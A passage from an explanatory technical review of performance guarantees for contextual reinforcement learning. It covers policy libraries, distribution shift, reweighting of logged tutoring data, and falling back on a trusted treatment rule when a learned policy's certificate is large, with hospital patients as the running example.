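Each ball requires its own data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for 10 states, 3 actions and ε = 0.1 allows about 30 million bad episodes per ball, or 12 billion for a single measurement. The lower bound of Modi and colleagues means that no algorithm can prevent the number of bad episodes from growing in proportion to the number of balls.

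Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, compare contexts by performance instead. They ask how many policies a library needs if every context must have one that performs at most ε worse there than in the context it was trained for. This can take far fewer policies, because some differences between contexts don't affect performance. For example, two patients may respond very differently to a drug that the policy never prescribes. Cover-Rmax would have to separate them, but one policy can serve both.

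In the simplest example, contexts range from 0 to 1 and performance falls by 1 per unit of distance. Ten policies are enough for a tolerance of 0.05. Under stronger conditions, the number of policies provably still grows like ε^(−d), where ε is the tolerance and d is the number of measurements. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many policies with two measurements and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

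A hospital could keep such a library after learning stops and choose a policy for each new patient. But the guarantee is weaker than a limit on the optimality gap, because a policy may keep its return of 0.6 in a context where the best policy achieves 0.9. Tests in a limited number of contexts also can't guarantee performance in the contexts between them unless the hospital knows how quickly performance can change with context.

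*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) considers learning from a single context. It assumes that the effect of a small change in context is smooth, as it is for mass or friction in many physical systems. This assumption seems harder to justify for patients, because a single gene can change the effect of a drug.

### When the distribution shifts or the features are wrong

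If no context becomes more than C times as common, the average gap grows by at most a factor of C, so a guarantee on the average still holds in a weaker form. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses an assumption of this kind to extend a regret bound to drifting contexts. But C can be large. Suppose the average gap is 0.01 because a rule fails everyone in a group that makes up 1% of patients. If that group grows to 40%, the average gap becomes 0.4.

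Robust methods optimize for the worst distribution within a set distance of the original one. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows why this is hard. In its hardest tasks, half of all cases share one easy context and the rest are spread evenly over many hard ones. An adversary can move cases from the easy context to any hard one. If there are 50 hard contexts and the adversary moves 10% of all cases to one of them, that context grows from 1% to 11% of the total. The learner has to do well in all 50 because the adversary could choose any of them.

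Shifts can also occur within the training data. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) describes a tutoring system whose later rounds include only students who kept using it. The researchers correct for this by reweighting. If strong students make up 40% of the target population but 80% of a later round, each strong student counts half and each weaker student counts three times. Reweighting can't help with a group that is missing from the data.

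All these corrections assume that the same action has the same effect in the same context. *Learning with Incomplete Context* (2025) states a similar condition for its bounds, which still hold under a mild shift in contexts if the relationship between observed and missing information stays the same. If the drug itself changes, old data are misleading even for familiar patients.

The table separates a shift in contexts from an error in the model.

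| Guarantee | Contexts shift | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | Weakens in proportion to the shift | Fails if the proof assumed linear rewards |
| UPAC-OFUL and FLUTE | Holds, but mistakes can resume | Fails |
| Cover-Rmax | Holds, but unfamiliar balls need new data | Fails if contexts vary faster than assumed |
| Certificate for the present context | Holds | May be small when the gap is large |

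Steier lists learning from fixed data with a wrong model as an open problem. The error then comes from the model's poor fit, limited data and poor coverage of the relevant states, and researchers don't yet have sharp results on how these interact.

### Falling back on a trusted policy

A certificate for the current context can protect patients even when the population shifts. Suppose the hospital uses the learned policy only for patients whose certificate is at most 0.2, and treats the others with a trusted policy, such as its existing treatment rule. If the model is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no patient treated with the learned policy has a gap above 0.2. This holds for any order of contexts and after any stop, as long as the program can still calculate certificates.

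The agent then uses the trusted policy more often after a shift. If the share of patients with unfamiliar contexts rises from 1% to 40% of 1,000 a week, doctors need to treat 400 patients instead of ten, and the hospital must have enough staff to do so. Large certificates also identify the patients who would be most useful to recruit for a supervised trial.

Modi and colleagues' linear learner is based on KWIK learning, so it can provide a yes-or-no version of this rule. While learning, it explores actions whose effects it doesn't know in the present context. After a stop, a hospital would want to avoid those actions, so it could switch to the trusted policy whenever the learned policy might lead to one.

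The trusted policy must also be good enough for the patient in question. A test that compares average returns with a baseline can't establish this. Suppose the existing rule has a return of 0.60 for every patient, and a new policy has a return of 0.66 for 90% of patients but 0.30 for the rest. The new policy's average is 0.624, so given enough data it would pass the test, even though it halves the return for one patient in ten.

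A wrong model is more dangerous, because a certificate that is wrongly small never triggers the fallback. Steier recommends checking separately how well the data cover the cases where the policy will be used. If coverage is poor, he advises estimating a range for the policy's return and waiting for more data before deployment. These checks may still miss an error in the features. The hospital can look for one by following up a random sample of patients, which requires no model of how contexts affect outcomes. With 10,000 patients, the margin of error for the average outcome is 0.012, as in the tests of finished policies, but for a group that makes up 1% of the sample it is 0.12.
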